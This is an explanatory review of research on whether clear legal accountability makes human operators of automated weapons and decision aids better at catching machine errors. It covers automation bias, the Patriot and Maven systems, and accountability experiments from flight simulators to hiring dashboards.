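# Does clear legal responsibility improve how human operators supervise automated weapons?

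## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

An automated weapon detects, identifies or engages targets at least partly by itself. Armed forces have fielded such weapons for decades, and nearly all of them have a human operator who watches the machine work and steps in when needed, a job engineers call supervisory control. Some lawyers and engineers argue that these operators would catch more of the machine's errors if they were clearly answerable for what they and the machine do together. The argument fits everyday experience, since most people have double-checked work they expected to be asked about. But its experimental support is thin and consists of a few laboratory studies, mostly with students in simulators.

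### One operator at one console

The Patriot is the US Army's ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. Its operator sits at a console while the system scans the sky, detects an object and classifies it. Depending on the mode, the system then either waits for the operator to authorise the engagement or fires unless the operator halts it. In both modes, the operator can still abort while the missile is in flight.

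Operators have little time for any of this. On 22 March 2003, operators accepted an automated system's classification of an approaching object as an Iraqi missile and shot down a British military aircraft, killing its two crew members. The legal scholar Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, says the operators had about a minute. ARI, a US policy group that wants Congress to regulate such weapons, says they had under ten seconds. In a minute, an operator might compare the object's track with other information or call another unit, but in ten seconds they would hardly have time to read the screen.

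A person is *in the loop* if the machine needs their approval to act, and *on the loop* if it acts unless they stop it. A Patriot can run either way. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects warships from incoming missiles, searches, tracks and fires by itself while a sailor on the loop stands ready to stop it.

Newer weapons are harder to label. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose the Bullfrog, a robotic mount for a standard machine gun, to defend its units against drones. *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (Sampson, 2026) describes how it detects and tracks a drone and then aims the gun automatically. According to TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026), an operator must approve every shot, which puts the operator in the loop. But Sengupta, in *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea,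 UAE*, written for the defence publisher Janes, calls the Bullfrog fully autonomous with a human on the loop. Both descriptions may fit the hardware. Some weapons can operate without approval, and only doctrine and policy keep them in a mode that requires it, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. A change of orders could move the operator of such a weapon from in the loop to on the loop.

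US policy applies one broad standard to both arrangements. Weapons must let operators exercise what the Department of War calls "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and operators must act with appropriate care and within the law of war.

Maven is the least obvious example of an automated weapon, because it fires nothing. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications, then proposes targets along with the unit and munitions to strike them. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that officers supposedly review every target before a strike order goes out, so they are in the loop. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 campaign against Iran, or about 340 a day. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper,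 2026) reports that Maven had over 100,000 users by September, up from about 50,000 in January. Maven reviewers don't have to react to an incoming missile, but the number of targets still puts them under time pressure.

### What "responsible" can mean

The word "responsible" has several meanings in this debate, and the claim only makes sense if each has its own name. *Accountability* is the expectation of having to justify one's conduct to someone who can reward or punish. *Legal responsibility* is exposure to criminal, disciplinary or civil penalties for an act or a failure to act. *Felt responsibility* is how far operators believe they personally must answer for the outcome. *Causal responsibility* is the share of the outcome that the operator's own choices determine.

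An example from Coco shows how much these can differ in a single case. An armed drone on patrol reports an enemy military vehicle and requests permission to fire. The operator agrees, and the vehicle turns out to be a civilian car. If the screen showed only a blurred shape and the drone's label, almost anyone would have agreed, so the operator's causal responsibility is slight. Legal responsibility could be total under a law that punishes the result whatever the operator knew, or nil under a law that requires intent. Under either law, the operator's commander can still demand an explanation, so the operator can be held accountable without going to court. Felt responsibility could also vary, since one operator might lose sleep over the car for years and another might conclude that the drone was at fault.

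If the operator also had a second camera feed that plainly showed a family in the car, the legal rule would be the same, but the operator's causal responsibility would be much greater because looking at that feed would have changed their answer.

The engineers Douer and Meyer (2018) point out in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* that an operator of an automated system can be fully legally responsible for a bad outcome while having contributed very little to it. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 had the same mismatch in mind when they discussed current targeting software. One of them, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

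### The errors a supervisor makes

An operator who never checks the second feed shows *automation bias*, which means relying on a machine's output instead of checking other available information. Experts are prone to it too, according to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Approving the strike on the car is a *commission error*, which means following a wrong machine recommendation despite contradictory information that the operator had or would have found by looking properly. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not report it. For example, the drone might correctly identify a military vehicle but not detect the civilians next to it, and the operator, hearing no alert, might miss them too. *Complacency* means monitoring a machine less than its reliability warrants, and Coco notes that a long run of accurate performance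 encourages it.

The terms "commission" and "omission" can mislead because psychologists and lawyers may apply them differently. If an on-the-loop operator does nothing while the machine fires at the wrong target, psychologists call this a commission error because the operator went along with a wrong decision. A lawyer may call it an omission because the operator failed to act.

Too little trust is also dangerous. An operator who overrules the machine when it is right, which is called *over-rejection*, may let a real missile through. Coco mentions reports that distrust of a computer's assessment contributed to the US warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Anyone who tests a way of making operators more suspicious therefore has to count mistakes caused by too little trust as well as those caused by too much.

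### The claim as a chain

In these terms, the claim has four steps:

1. The law covers the error, so that an operator who misses it faces a penalty.
2. The operator knows this and feels answerable for the outcome.
3. Feeling answerable changes how the operator checks the machine.
4. The *human-system outcome*, the result that person and machine produce together, improves.

The claim fails if any step fails. A statute that requires intent may not cover the drone operator. A soldier may know the rule and still feel that the machine made the decision. Someone who does feel answerable may put the extra effort into a defensible paper trail rather than into checking. Someone who does try to check may have no second feed to look at, or may start vetoing good engagements. Partial weaknesses also compound. If each step held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, the whole chain would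 hold in about two out of five.

The claim concerns how clear legal responsibility affects the operator's attention and judgement. A law might also help indirectly, because an army that fears liability could buy clearer displays or give its operators more time. That effect would depend on designers and commanders, and would need separate evidence.

### From the flight simulator to the statute book

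*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) brought the idea from aviation psychology to weapons. Cummings, then an assistant professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, worried that people who use automated decision aids come to think the machine is in charge and lose their own sense of responsibility. Earlier psychologists had argued that people who expect to justify their judgements think more self-critically, but their experiments concerned judgements about other people and involved no machines. Cummings found evidence about automation in a 2000 flight-simulator experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which accountable participants made fewer omission and commission errors. She asked how designers could build systems that promote accountability, if it reduces automation bias.

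Cummings thought that most accountability would come from an organisation's structure and its senior management's policies. Her one concrete suggestion for designers was that systems which need the fewest people for a decision might suffer less from social loafing, the tendency to feel less responsible for a task when sharing it with a group. She added that operators may come to treat the computer as another member of the group and shift responsibility onto it as well as onto their colleagues. If this is right, an army that adds a second and a third reviewer to every Maven target could find that each of them checks less.

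Cummings tested none of this, and said that the question deserved far more research. Accountability takes up only a short part of her paper, most of which is about the "moral buffer", the psychological distance that an interface can put between people and the harm they do. Her own weapons example also fits the idea poorly, because a stronger sense of accountability would not have fixed the problems she describes. The Patriot crews had only ten seconds to veto the computer, their displays were confusing, and they had too little training.

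Seventeen years later, Coco invited lawmakers to consider punishing operators of automated weapons for negligence, or even without proof of any guilty state of mind, partly because such laws "may contribute to incentivizing human operators to increase standards of care". He cites the same flight-simulator experiment and two later publications as evidence, but concedes that the conclusion is "not uncontroversial". His footnotes cite one of the two publications, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, as support for both the effect and the doubt about it.

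The accountability tested in the simulator differs considerably from the kind the proposed statute would create. Participants had to justify themselves to researchers, whereas Cummings was concerned with interfaces and organisations, and Coco with criminal courts. Because the experimenters made people accountable directly, their results bear on how accountability changes checking and whether it improves performance. Whether a criminal statute can make a soldier at a console feel the same accountability is a separate question, and neither Cummings nor Coco offers evidence on it.

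### Better results or justice

Many people want clear responsibility because they think somebody should answer for it when a weapon wrongly kills someone. NATO's principles for military AI include the rule that "clear human responsibility shall apply", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a 2026 legal commentary in JURIST, argues that the law on who bears responsibility has not caught up with weapons already in the field. None of these positions depends on operators becoming more careful.

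On 28 February 2026 a US cruise missile struck a girls' primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to a preliminary military assessment described by Klare, US intelligence maps did not show that the building had been converted from military to civilian use, and it had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and it is unclear whether AI played any part. The demand that someone answer for those deaths is a moral one, and it would stand even if punishment did not make future reviewers more careful. Whether the threat of prosecution would have led a reviewer to question an out-of-date map is an empirical question, and the threat might well have made no difference if nothing on the screen contradicted the map. Punishing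 a blameless operator might also frighten others into checking more carefully, but it would still be unjust.

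## Do supervisors make fewer errors when they are held accountable?

Psychologists have tested the later steps of the chain by making some people accountable for their work with an automated aid and comparing them with people who were not. The results are mixed. Accountable students made fewer errors in a flight simulator, and accountability also seemed to help students in a simulated combat task. But accountable professional pilots did not improve significantly, and people who were told about an actual legal duty to check a computer's recommendations did not check significantly more than others did.

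### What an imperfect aid does to performance

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, ran an experiment with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick to measure how many errors people make because they have an automated aid. They published it in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the method in full.

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight flights of just over eight minutes on a simplified flight simulator. They gave most of their attention to using a joystick to keep a moving circle lined up with a symbol for their own aircraft. They also had to watch four gauges and a map. When a gauge went into the red, they had ten seconds to press its button. When three gauges went red together, they had to press a reset button instead. When the aircraft passed a marker on the map, they had to press a button that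 stood for a radio call.

Half of the students handled these 100 events alone, and the other half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and recommended the wrong response to another six. Skitka told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always right, so a student who kept checking them could have caught all 12 failures.

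On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one of them followed none, and 23% followed all six. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), an article in the trade magazine Aviation Today, presents the gap between the two groups as a warning about modern cockpit design.

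Yet the aided students did better overall. They responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for the students without an aid. Splitting the totals shows why:

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 events on which the aid was wrong | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

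The aid added about 11 correct responses and prevented about six others. At those rates, it would have stopped helping overall if it had failed on about one event in five.

If accountability led the aided students to catch all 12 failures while still relying on the aid the rest of the time, they would score about 95. If it made them distrust the aid so much that they ignored it, they would fall back to about 84, which is worse than with no intervention. In both cases, a researcher who counted only omission and commission errors would report a large improvement. A weapon's users might accept the lower total if each wrongful engagement matters more than several missed threats, but they would need to know they were making that trade.

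The students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Overrating the aid therefore does not explain why they followed it. Skitka found a possible reason in a questionnaire that they filled in afterwards. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map had made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and around 0.6 for commission errors.

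This is weak evidence about causes. Students who thought the aid made them more accurate also made more errors, so the answers may partly reflect how much each student liked the aid. A student who had simply followed the prompts for an hour might also well describe that afterwards as off-loading responsibility. Still, if people make errors because they hand responsibility to the machine, making them keep it might reduce those errors.

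### The experiment behind the claim

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tried this remedy in the 2000 experiment that Cummings and Coco both cite. The task was again a simulated flight with an imperfect aid, but the researchers made some participants accountable before they started. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) report in *Check the box!* that participants who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias and checked the aid's recommendations more often. Wilkins (2019) reports in a master's thesis at Arizona State University, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, that both omission and commission errors fell.

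This is the best evidence for the claim because the researchers decided who would be accountable, so the difference can't be explained by careful people choosing to feel accountable. Kupfer and colleagues add that the participants who answered for their overall performance made better decisions, which suggests that they did not just start ignoring the aid. But neither Kupfer and colleagues nor Wilkins give error rates, so their accounts establish the direction of the effect but not its size.

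The benefit came from accountability for broad goals, and a narrower goal might have had a different effect. A student held accountable only for keeping the circle lined up would have had a reason to look at the gauges less. Weapon operators answer for several things, including speed, missed threats and wrongful engagements, and having to justify one of them could draw their attention away from the others. Wilkins suggests that designers might narrow operators' attention on purpose. The operator of a complex drone can't attend to every part of it, so accountability might direct their effort to the part where a person is most useful.

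Wilkins also points out that in earlier experiments the researcher posed as an authority figure and stayed in the room. People comply more when someone in charge is nearby, so the researcher's presence may explain some of the improvement. A soldier on a night shift may have nobody watching, and a criminal statute is a more distant authority than a researcher in the same room.

These experiments may also understate the effect of accountability, because the comparison group may already have felt accountable. Kupfer and colleagues report that Skitka's team found it hard to create a group that did not feel accountable, because people who take part in experiments expect researchers to evaluate them.

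### Professional pilots did not respond

Students in a simulator have no training and nothing to lose, but Mosier and Skitka's group also tested professionals. *Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes an experiment with pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated flights in which they could make omission and commission errors. Accountability imposed by the researchers had no significant effect on the pilots' performance.

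Mosier and colleagues then looked at the data another way. They found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to double-check the automation against other cues, and less likely to make errors.

The second finding cannot show that feeling accountable leads pilots to make fewer errors. The researchers did not choose which pilots would feel accountable, so those pilots may have differed from the rest in other ways. Suppose that ten of 20 pilots are careful by temperament and make one error each, while the other ten make three each. If eight of the careful pilots and two of the others say they feel accountable, the ten who feel accountable will average 1.4 errors and the ten who don't will average 2.6, even though the feeling has changed nobody's behaviour.

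Performing well may also have led pilots to report feeling accountable, since that is easier to say after checking everything and flying well than after letting the computer fly. The pilots' accounts of their own thinking were not very reliable either. Mosier and colleagues found that they tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. The comparison deserves extra caution because the researchers made it after the planned one had failed, and anyone who divides a group of pilots in enough ways will eventually find one that separates good performers from bad ones.

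The failure of the planned comparison also has more than one possible explanation. The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect, or the pilots may have felt accountable already. They answer to an airline and a regulator every working day, so a researcher's request may have added little. This second explanation would weaken the case that clear legal responsibility improves supervision. Soldiers already answer to their commanders and are subject to military discipline, so a new statute might add little for them too.

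Lawmakers can control what a rule says but have much less control over which operators feel accountable under it, so the planned comparison is closer to their situation than the later one. If the later finding held up in other studies, an army would most naturally use it to select operators who already feel accountable.

### How the two results became one

The group had worked on accountability for some years before it published the pilot and student experiments separately. *Automation and Accountability in a Low Fidelity Flight Task* (Heers, Marchioro and colleagues, 1994) was a one-page conference paper on the subject. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) combined the results from two groups of participants. It described accountability as a "debiasing" intervention and reported that people who "perceived themselves as accountable"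 showed significantly less automation bias.

In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) described two experiments, one with students and one with commercial pilots. They too reported that participants who perceived themselves as accountable checked more and made fewer errors in both experiments.

These summaries compare people by how accountable they felt, but omit whether the people the researchers had *made* accountable did better. The 1998 article appears to describe the same experiment, and it shows that pilots who were made accountable did no better. The 1996 papers are therefore poor support for the claim that imposing accountability reduces automation bias among professionals. They should probably not count as additional experiments either, since the group seems to have published the same data again later.

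### A simulated combat task

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) had 52 undergraduates do a simulated combat identification task, in which they had to tell friend from enemy with the help of an automated aid. The aid was right 60% of the time for some students and 80% for others, and the researchers made some of the students accountable. Students with the 60% aid made more identification errors than students with the 80% aid, but this difference disappeared among accountable students.

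This experiment is the closest of these to the work of a weapon operator, and it supports the claim. Accountable students probably noticed how bad the 60% aid was and relied more on their own eyes. But the gap between the two reliability groups could also have closed because accountable students with the 80% aid did worse, having started to doubt good advice (over-rejection). Telling these explanations apart would require comparing accountable and unaccountable students at each level of reliability. If Shah and Bliss divided their students evenly, each of those four groups had only 13 people, which is too few to measure anything but a large effect with confidence.

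The aids were also poor. An army would be unlikely to field a system that misidentified 40% of objects, and an attentive student would soon learn to distrust one. Operators of a good system face a harder problem, because it may be right hundreds of times in a row before it makes an error. Accountability may help people act on doubts they already have without making them more likely to question a machine they have never seen fail.

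### More help for the machine, no clear gain overall

Wilkins tested whether accountability works without an authority figure in the room. His participants, mostly students aged about 21, played a computer game in which they ran a hospital next to one run by an automated agent. Each hospital earned a point for every patient it treated. Doctors, nurses and surgeons were scarce. Players could lend theirs to the agent, which lent its own staff about as generously as they did. The main game lasted 16 minutes.

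Half of the players read on a training slide that an expert would interview them afterwards about their strategies. The other half heard that a broken hard drive had stopped the researchers from collecting data, and an unplugged drive lay next to the computer to make the story convincing. Wilkins analysed 20 players in each group.

| Average result | Interview announced | "No data collected" |
|---|---|---|
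| Staff lent to the agent | 13.9 | 9.25 |
| Patients treated by the agent | 57.95 | 53.2 |
| Patients treated by the player | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Patients treated by both | 137.55 | 135.8 |

The first three differences are statistically significant. The accountable players lent the agent more staff, so the agent treated more patients and the players treated fewer. The combined score, which is the human-system outcome, rose by 1.75 patients, or about 1%, which was not significant. Wilkins's figures are compatible with an effect on this score of anywhere from about two fewer patients to about five more.

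Wilkins sees the lending as a sign that accountable players cared more about the whole system. They may also have been thinking of the interview, since helping the other hospital is easy to defend. The experiment can't separate these motives because both lead to the same behaviour. On average, accountable players rated their effort slightly lower than the other group did and felt slightly less prepared to justify their decisions, but neither difference was significant.

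The result is harder to apply to weapons because players in the comparison group believed that nobody would ever see what they had done, while military operators generally know that their systems keep records. Moving from ordinary record-keeping to a legal penalty might change behaviour much less than moving from complete privacy to an interview. The task also differed from supervision because the agent made no planted mistakes for the players to catch. The experiment therefore shows whether accountability makes people cooperate with a machine, but provides little evidence about automation bias.

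In a later article, *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021), 40 participants coordinated with an AI agent over shared resources. The article appears to be the journal version of the thesis, so the two should count as one experiment.

### Telling people about a legal duty

Unlike the researchers in these studies, Kupfer and colleagues mentioned the law to their participants, who played recruiters using an AI dashboard to choose job applicants. Of the 93 participants whose results they analysed, 90% were full-time students, mostly in psychology.

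Each participant selected applicants for two jobs. For each job, the dashboard rated ten applicants, and the participant had up to ten minutes to choose the best five. The researchers planted three errors in each set of ratings. Two applicants who lacked an essential qualification scored too high, and one scored too low because the dashboard had failed to recognise an academic title. Participants could find the errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

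All three groups read basic instructions, and two read additional material. One of these read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information. The other, the "responsibility" group, read about Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. This group also read that they were obliged to verify the dashboard's ratings, were responsible for the decision, and would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

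The software recorded every page that participants opened. For the first job, the average number of visits to the detailed pages on applicants' education, abilities and personality was:

- 8.3 with the basic instructions only
- 10.5 with the legal duty
- 15.2 with the warning about errors

Only the warning made a significant difference. The responsibility group did not choose significantly better applicants either. For the first job, it picked 4.16 of the five best applicants on average, compared with 4.10 in the basic group. For the second, it picked 4.19, compared with 4.46 in the basic group.

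The responsibility group scored 3.50 out of 5 on the researchers' measure of felt responsibility, and the basic group scored 2.64. These scores are only weak evidence that the chain breaks between its second and third steps, with people feeling more responsible but still not checking more, because the measure was poor. Participants rated whether they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible *due to the GDPR*. Those who had never read about the GDPR had little reason to agree, however responsible they felt. The measure also relied on people's reports of their own checking, and the responsibility group claimed more checking than the software recorded. The legal instruction may have taught people what answer to give without making them feel any different.

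The experiment leaves open the possibility that legal duties help. Participants varied so much that the effect of the legal instruction could lie anywhere between about four fewer page visits and eight more, and the top of that range is about as large as the effect of the warning. The task was also fairly easy. Most people already chose four of the best five applicants, which left little room for improvement, and even the group that read the warning did not choose significantly better. Across all participants, those who checked more tended to choose better, but this too is a correlation and could partly reflect how diligent they were.

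Kupfer and colleagues offer two explanations for finding no effect. Their comparison group may have expected an evaluation anyway, and earlier research suggests that holding people accountable for how they make a decision helps more than holding them accountable for the result. A further possibility is that the duty made no difference because the instructions mentioned no penalty and participants had little reason to expect legal consequences from a hiring exercise in a university computer room.

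Skitka's NASA report describes another experiment that fits this pattern. It put 144 students on the flight simulator, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. Some students learned that they *could* check the aid's instructions. Others learned that they *must*, and a third group got the same order together with an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Out of six wrong instructions, the students followed:

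- 3.84 if they could check
- 3.31 if they had to check
- 2.59 if they had to check and also knew about the errors

The order to check made no significant difference by itself, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen. The explanation reduced commission errors but not omission errors. So in both experiments, information about how the machine fails changed operators' behaviour when an obligation alone did not. A commander who wants more careful operators might therefore get more from an hour of training on a system's known faults than from a reminder of their duties. A commander could do both, and neither experiment tested an obligation backed by punishment.

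The paired students also provide a test of Cummings's worry about social loafing. Skitka told both members of each pair that they were responsible for monitoring the system, although only one pressed the buttons and the other also had arithmetic problems to do. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in the published version that pairs and individuals were equally likely to miss events and to follow wrong instructions. Pairs should have caught more errors than individuals if both members had kept checking as carefully as one person alone.

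### What nobody in these experiments faced

The table lists the experiments in which researchers made people accountable for their work with automation. It leaves out Skitka's 1999 and paired-student experiments, which compared other things.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Source of accountability | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosier and colleagues, 1998 | Professional pilots | Simulated flights with automation | Demands from the researchers | No significant effect on performance |
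| Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000 | Students | Simulated flight with an imperfect aid | Answering to researchers for overall performance or accuracy | Fewer omission and commission errors |
| Shah and Bliss, 2017 | 52 students | Simulated combat identification with a 60% or 80% reliable aid | Accountable and non-accountable groups | Extra errors with the 60% aid disappeared |
| Wilkins, 2019, and León and colleagues, 2021 | 40 people, mostly students | Hospital game with an automated agent | Announced interview, compared with "no data collected" | Agent's score rose, player's score fell, no significant change in the total |
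| Kupfer and colleagues, 2023 | 93 people, mostly students | Choosing job applicants with an AI dashboard | Legal duty to verify and an announced justification | No significant change in checking or choices |

Nobody in these experiments faced a real legal penalty. The worst that Wilkins's players or Kupfer's recruiters had to expect was an awkward interview with a researcher. The threat of prison might make people concentrate much harder, so the experiments could understate the benefits of legal responsibility. That threat might also do harm that a study without real penalties would not reveal.

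None of the participants belonged to a trained weapon crew. The pilots are the closest substitute, since they had training and a professional culture of responsibility, and accountability had no significant effect on them. Their results are better evidence about Patriot operators than the student results, unless there is reason to think that those operators resemble undergraduates more than airline pilots.

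The tasks were short. Wilkins's main game took 16 minutes, and Kupfer's two hiring tasks took at most 20 minutes. A crew may watch a screen for hours, and attention tends to fade over that time. Wilkins noted in 2019 that no one had studied how long the effect of accountability lasts. If it wears off after half an hour, a unit would have to keep renewing it, and a law that soldiers hear about once in training would do little.

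Where the failure rates are known, the machines also failed far more often than a usable weapon would. Shah and Bliss's aids were wrong 20% or 40% of the time, and Kupfer's dashboard misjudged three in ten applicants. Participants who checked these machines would soon find a mistake and so be rewarded for checking, whereas an operator who checks a reliable weapon may find no mistakes for months.

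The aids were also simpler than current AI systems. Skitka's 1999 experiment ran on a 1990s desktop computer, and Kupfer's dashboard was a mock-up with planted errors. A system that can present arguments for its recommendation might make a supervisor more or less careful. Conti and Romeo (2025) treat automation bias in collaboration between people and AI as a separate research topic, and it would be risky to assume that results from monitoring gauges apply to it.

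Researchers could run a better test by putting serving air-defence crews in a simulator for full shifts, telling half of them exactly which legal penalties a wrongful engagement carries, and hiding one or two false classifications among several hundred correct ones. They would then count how many wrong engagements each crew stopped and how many correct ones it blocked. The crews would not face real prosecution, since no ethics board would allow it, but they would at least be thinking about the penalty they would face in service.

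## Which kinds of accountability improve judgement?

Accountability reduced students' errors in a flight simulator but made no measurable difference to professional pilots. Such results may differ because accountability takes very different forms. People can answer to a friend or an opponent, for their reasoning or for the result, and they may or may not have already made up their minds. Psychologists have compared these forms in many experiments, most of which did not involve machines.

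Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, found that accountability improves judgement mainly when people learn of it before they decide and do not know what their audience wants to hear. Under other conditions it may have no effect or may strengthen a bias. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He added that, for accountability to help, people must respect the audience and must not feel pressed to justify what they have already said or done.

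### Self-criticism, self-justification and conformity

Tetlock had tested these conditions with Linda Skitka, who later ran the flight-simulator experiments. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their views on four disputed policies, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some were told that their answers would stay anonymous. The others expected to justify their views in a recorded conversation with a liberal, a conservative, or someone whose opinions they did not know.

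Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, and half afterwards. The researchers scored the complexity of those thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who saw only one side of an issue scored 1, and someone who saw two competing considerations without connecting them scored 3.

| Expected audience | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
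| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People thought in the most complex ways when they had not yet taken a position and did not know their audience's views. They could not just say what the audience wanted to hear, so they had to think of objections from any side. Tetlock and his colleagues call this pre-emptive self-criticism.

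Accountability had the opposite effect on people who had already taken a position. They thought in simpler terms than people who did not expect a conversation, because they spent their effort justifying that position.

Participants who knew their partner's politics often shifted their own views towards their partner's. On a seven-point scale, where higher scores were more liberal, people with no audience averaged 4.80. Those who expected a liberal partner averaged 5.49, and those who expected a conservative one averaged 4.37. The shift occurred only among people who wrote down their thoughts before rating their views, so Tetlock and colleagues concluded that participants had reasoned their way towards their partner's view. An operator who leans towards what a commander wants may likewise believe they have weighed the case on its merits.

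All the accountable participants knew about the conversation before they took a position, including those who ended up justifying themselves. Advance notice was therefore not enough, because its effect depended on whether they did their thinking before or after committing themselves. Similarly, a Patriot operator who has known the law since basic training may still look for reasons to fire after authorising an engagement, because they have a decision to defend even though they can still abort.

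The experiment provides little evidence about accuracy, since the policy questions had no right answers. Even the highest-scoring group averaged only about 2 out of 7. Participants also had five minutes to write, while an operator with ten seconds has little time to imagine any audience's objections.

### Answering for the method or for the result

*Process accountability* means answering for how one made a decision, and *outcome accountability* means answering for how it turned out. After an engagement, a reviewer judging process asks what the operator checked, and a reviewer judging outcome asks whether the target was hostile.

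Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, found that laboratory research mostly favours process accountability, which means holding people accountable for how they decide rather than for the results. In one experiment they cite (Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, 1996), participants estimated probabilities about other people's attitudes. Those held accountable for their process gave better-calibrated estimates, so the answers they called 70% likely were correct closer to 70% of the time. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates thought that demanding good results motivates people without guiding them, and compared it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player.

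That comparison may have been unfair to outcome accountability. According to Patil and colleagues, the process group expected an interview about its methods. The outcome group had its answers compared with a statistical model's predictions and could earn a bonus, but did not expect to meet anyone. The process group may have done better partly because somebody seemed interested in its members' thinking. Patil and colleagues see this problem in much of the research.

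They also point out that most experimenters did not tell participants what a good process was. Participants had to find a method that anyone might accept, much like people facing an audience with unknown views. Armies and companies usually write their procedures down, so people can satisfy a reviewer by following a bad procedure. If an operator's checklist is to confirm that the screen shows "hostile", the operator can complete it perfectly and still approve every target that the weapon has wrongly labelled hostile.

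The best kind of accountability also depends on the task. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, ran three studies in which people made judgements from several cues. Process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability when each cue added to or subtracted from the answer, but not when the meaning of one cue depended on the others. Identifying an aircraft can be either kind of task. An operator might treat high speed and a missing transponder signal as separate evidence that the aircraft is hostile. But the operator has to interpret a steep descent together with the aircraft's location, because it means something different near an airport than near a warship.

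### A ten-month test of outcome accountability

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, challenged the usual preference for process accountability. In their ten-month tournament, 1,850 people could forecast up to 137 world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process, or both equally. They based process scores on the quality of written explanations and on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often.

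Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with Brier scores, which add up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. When they averaged each group's forecasts, the scores were:

- 0.277 for outcome accountability
- 0.297 for both together
- 0.330 for process accountability

On a question with two possible answers, giving the right answer a 63% chance scores about 0.27, and giving it 59% scores about 0.34. The difference between the groups was therefore modest, though statistically significant. It was even smaller for individual forecasters, and on a second measure of individual accuracy it was not significant overall. Individuals in the two groups did about equally well on early questions, but the outcome group's advantage grew as the tournament went on.

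Forecasters held accountable for their process wrote more persuasive explanations than those held accountable for outcomes. Other forecasters changed their predictions after 10.6% of the times they viewed an explanation from the process group, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group. Each change improved accuracy by about the same amount whichever group had written the explanation. Similarly, a well-argued log might impress a review board even if the operator who wrote it is no better than others at spotting a false target.

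The tournament also included people with no accountability, who scored worse (0.411) than a comparison group that was accountable for its accuracy (0.282). Accountability may not explain the whole difference. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign people to the control condition at random, and the unaccountable forecasters also got no feedback, so they had less chance to learn from their mistakes.

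Chang and colleagues cite a 1999 flight-simulator experiment by Skitka's team as further evidence for outcome accountability, which they say helped pilots improvise. The team's 1999 experiment described earlier does not match that description, because it did not compare kinds of accountability.

Outcome accountability seems to work at least as well as process accountability when people face many similar problems and soon find out whether they were right. Weapon operators in service rarely get that repetition or feedback. For example, a Patriot crew may never face a false classification, and a Maven reviewer may never learn who was in a building they assessed. A training simulator could provide both by scoring hundreds of engagements and showing the operator each result.

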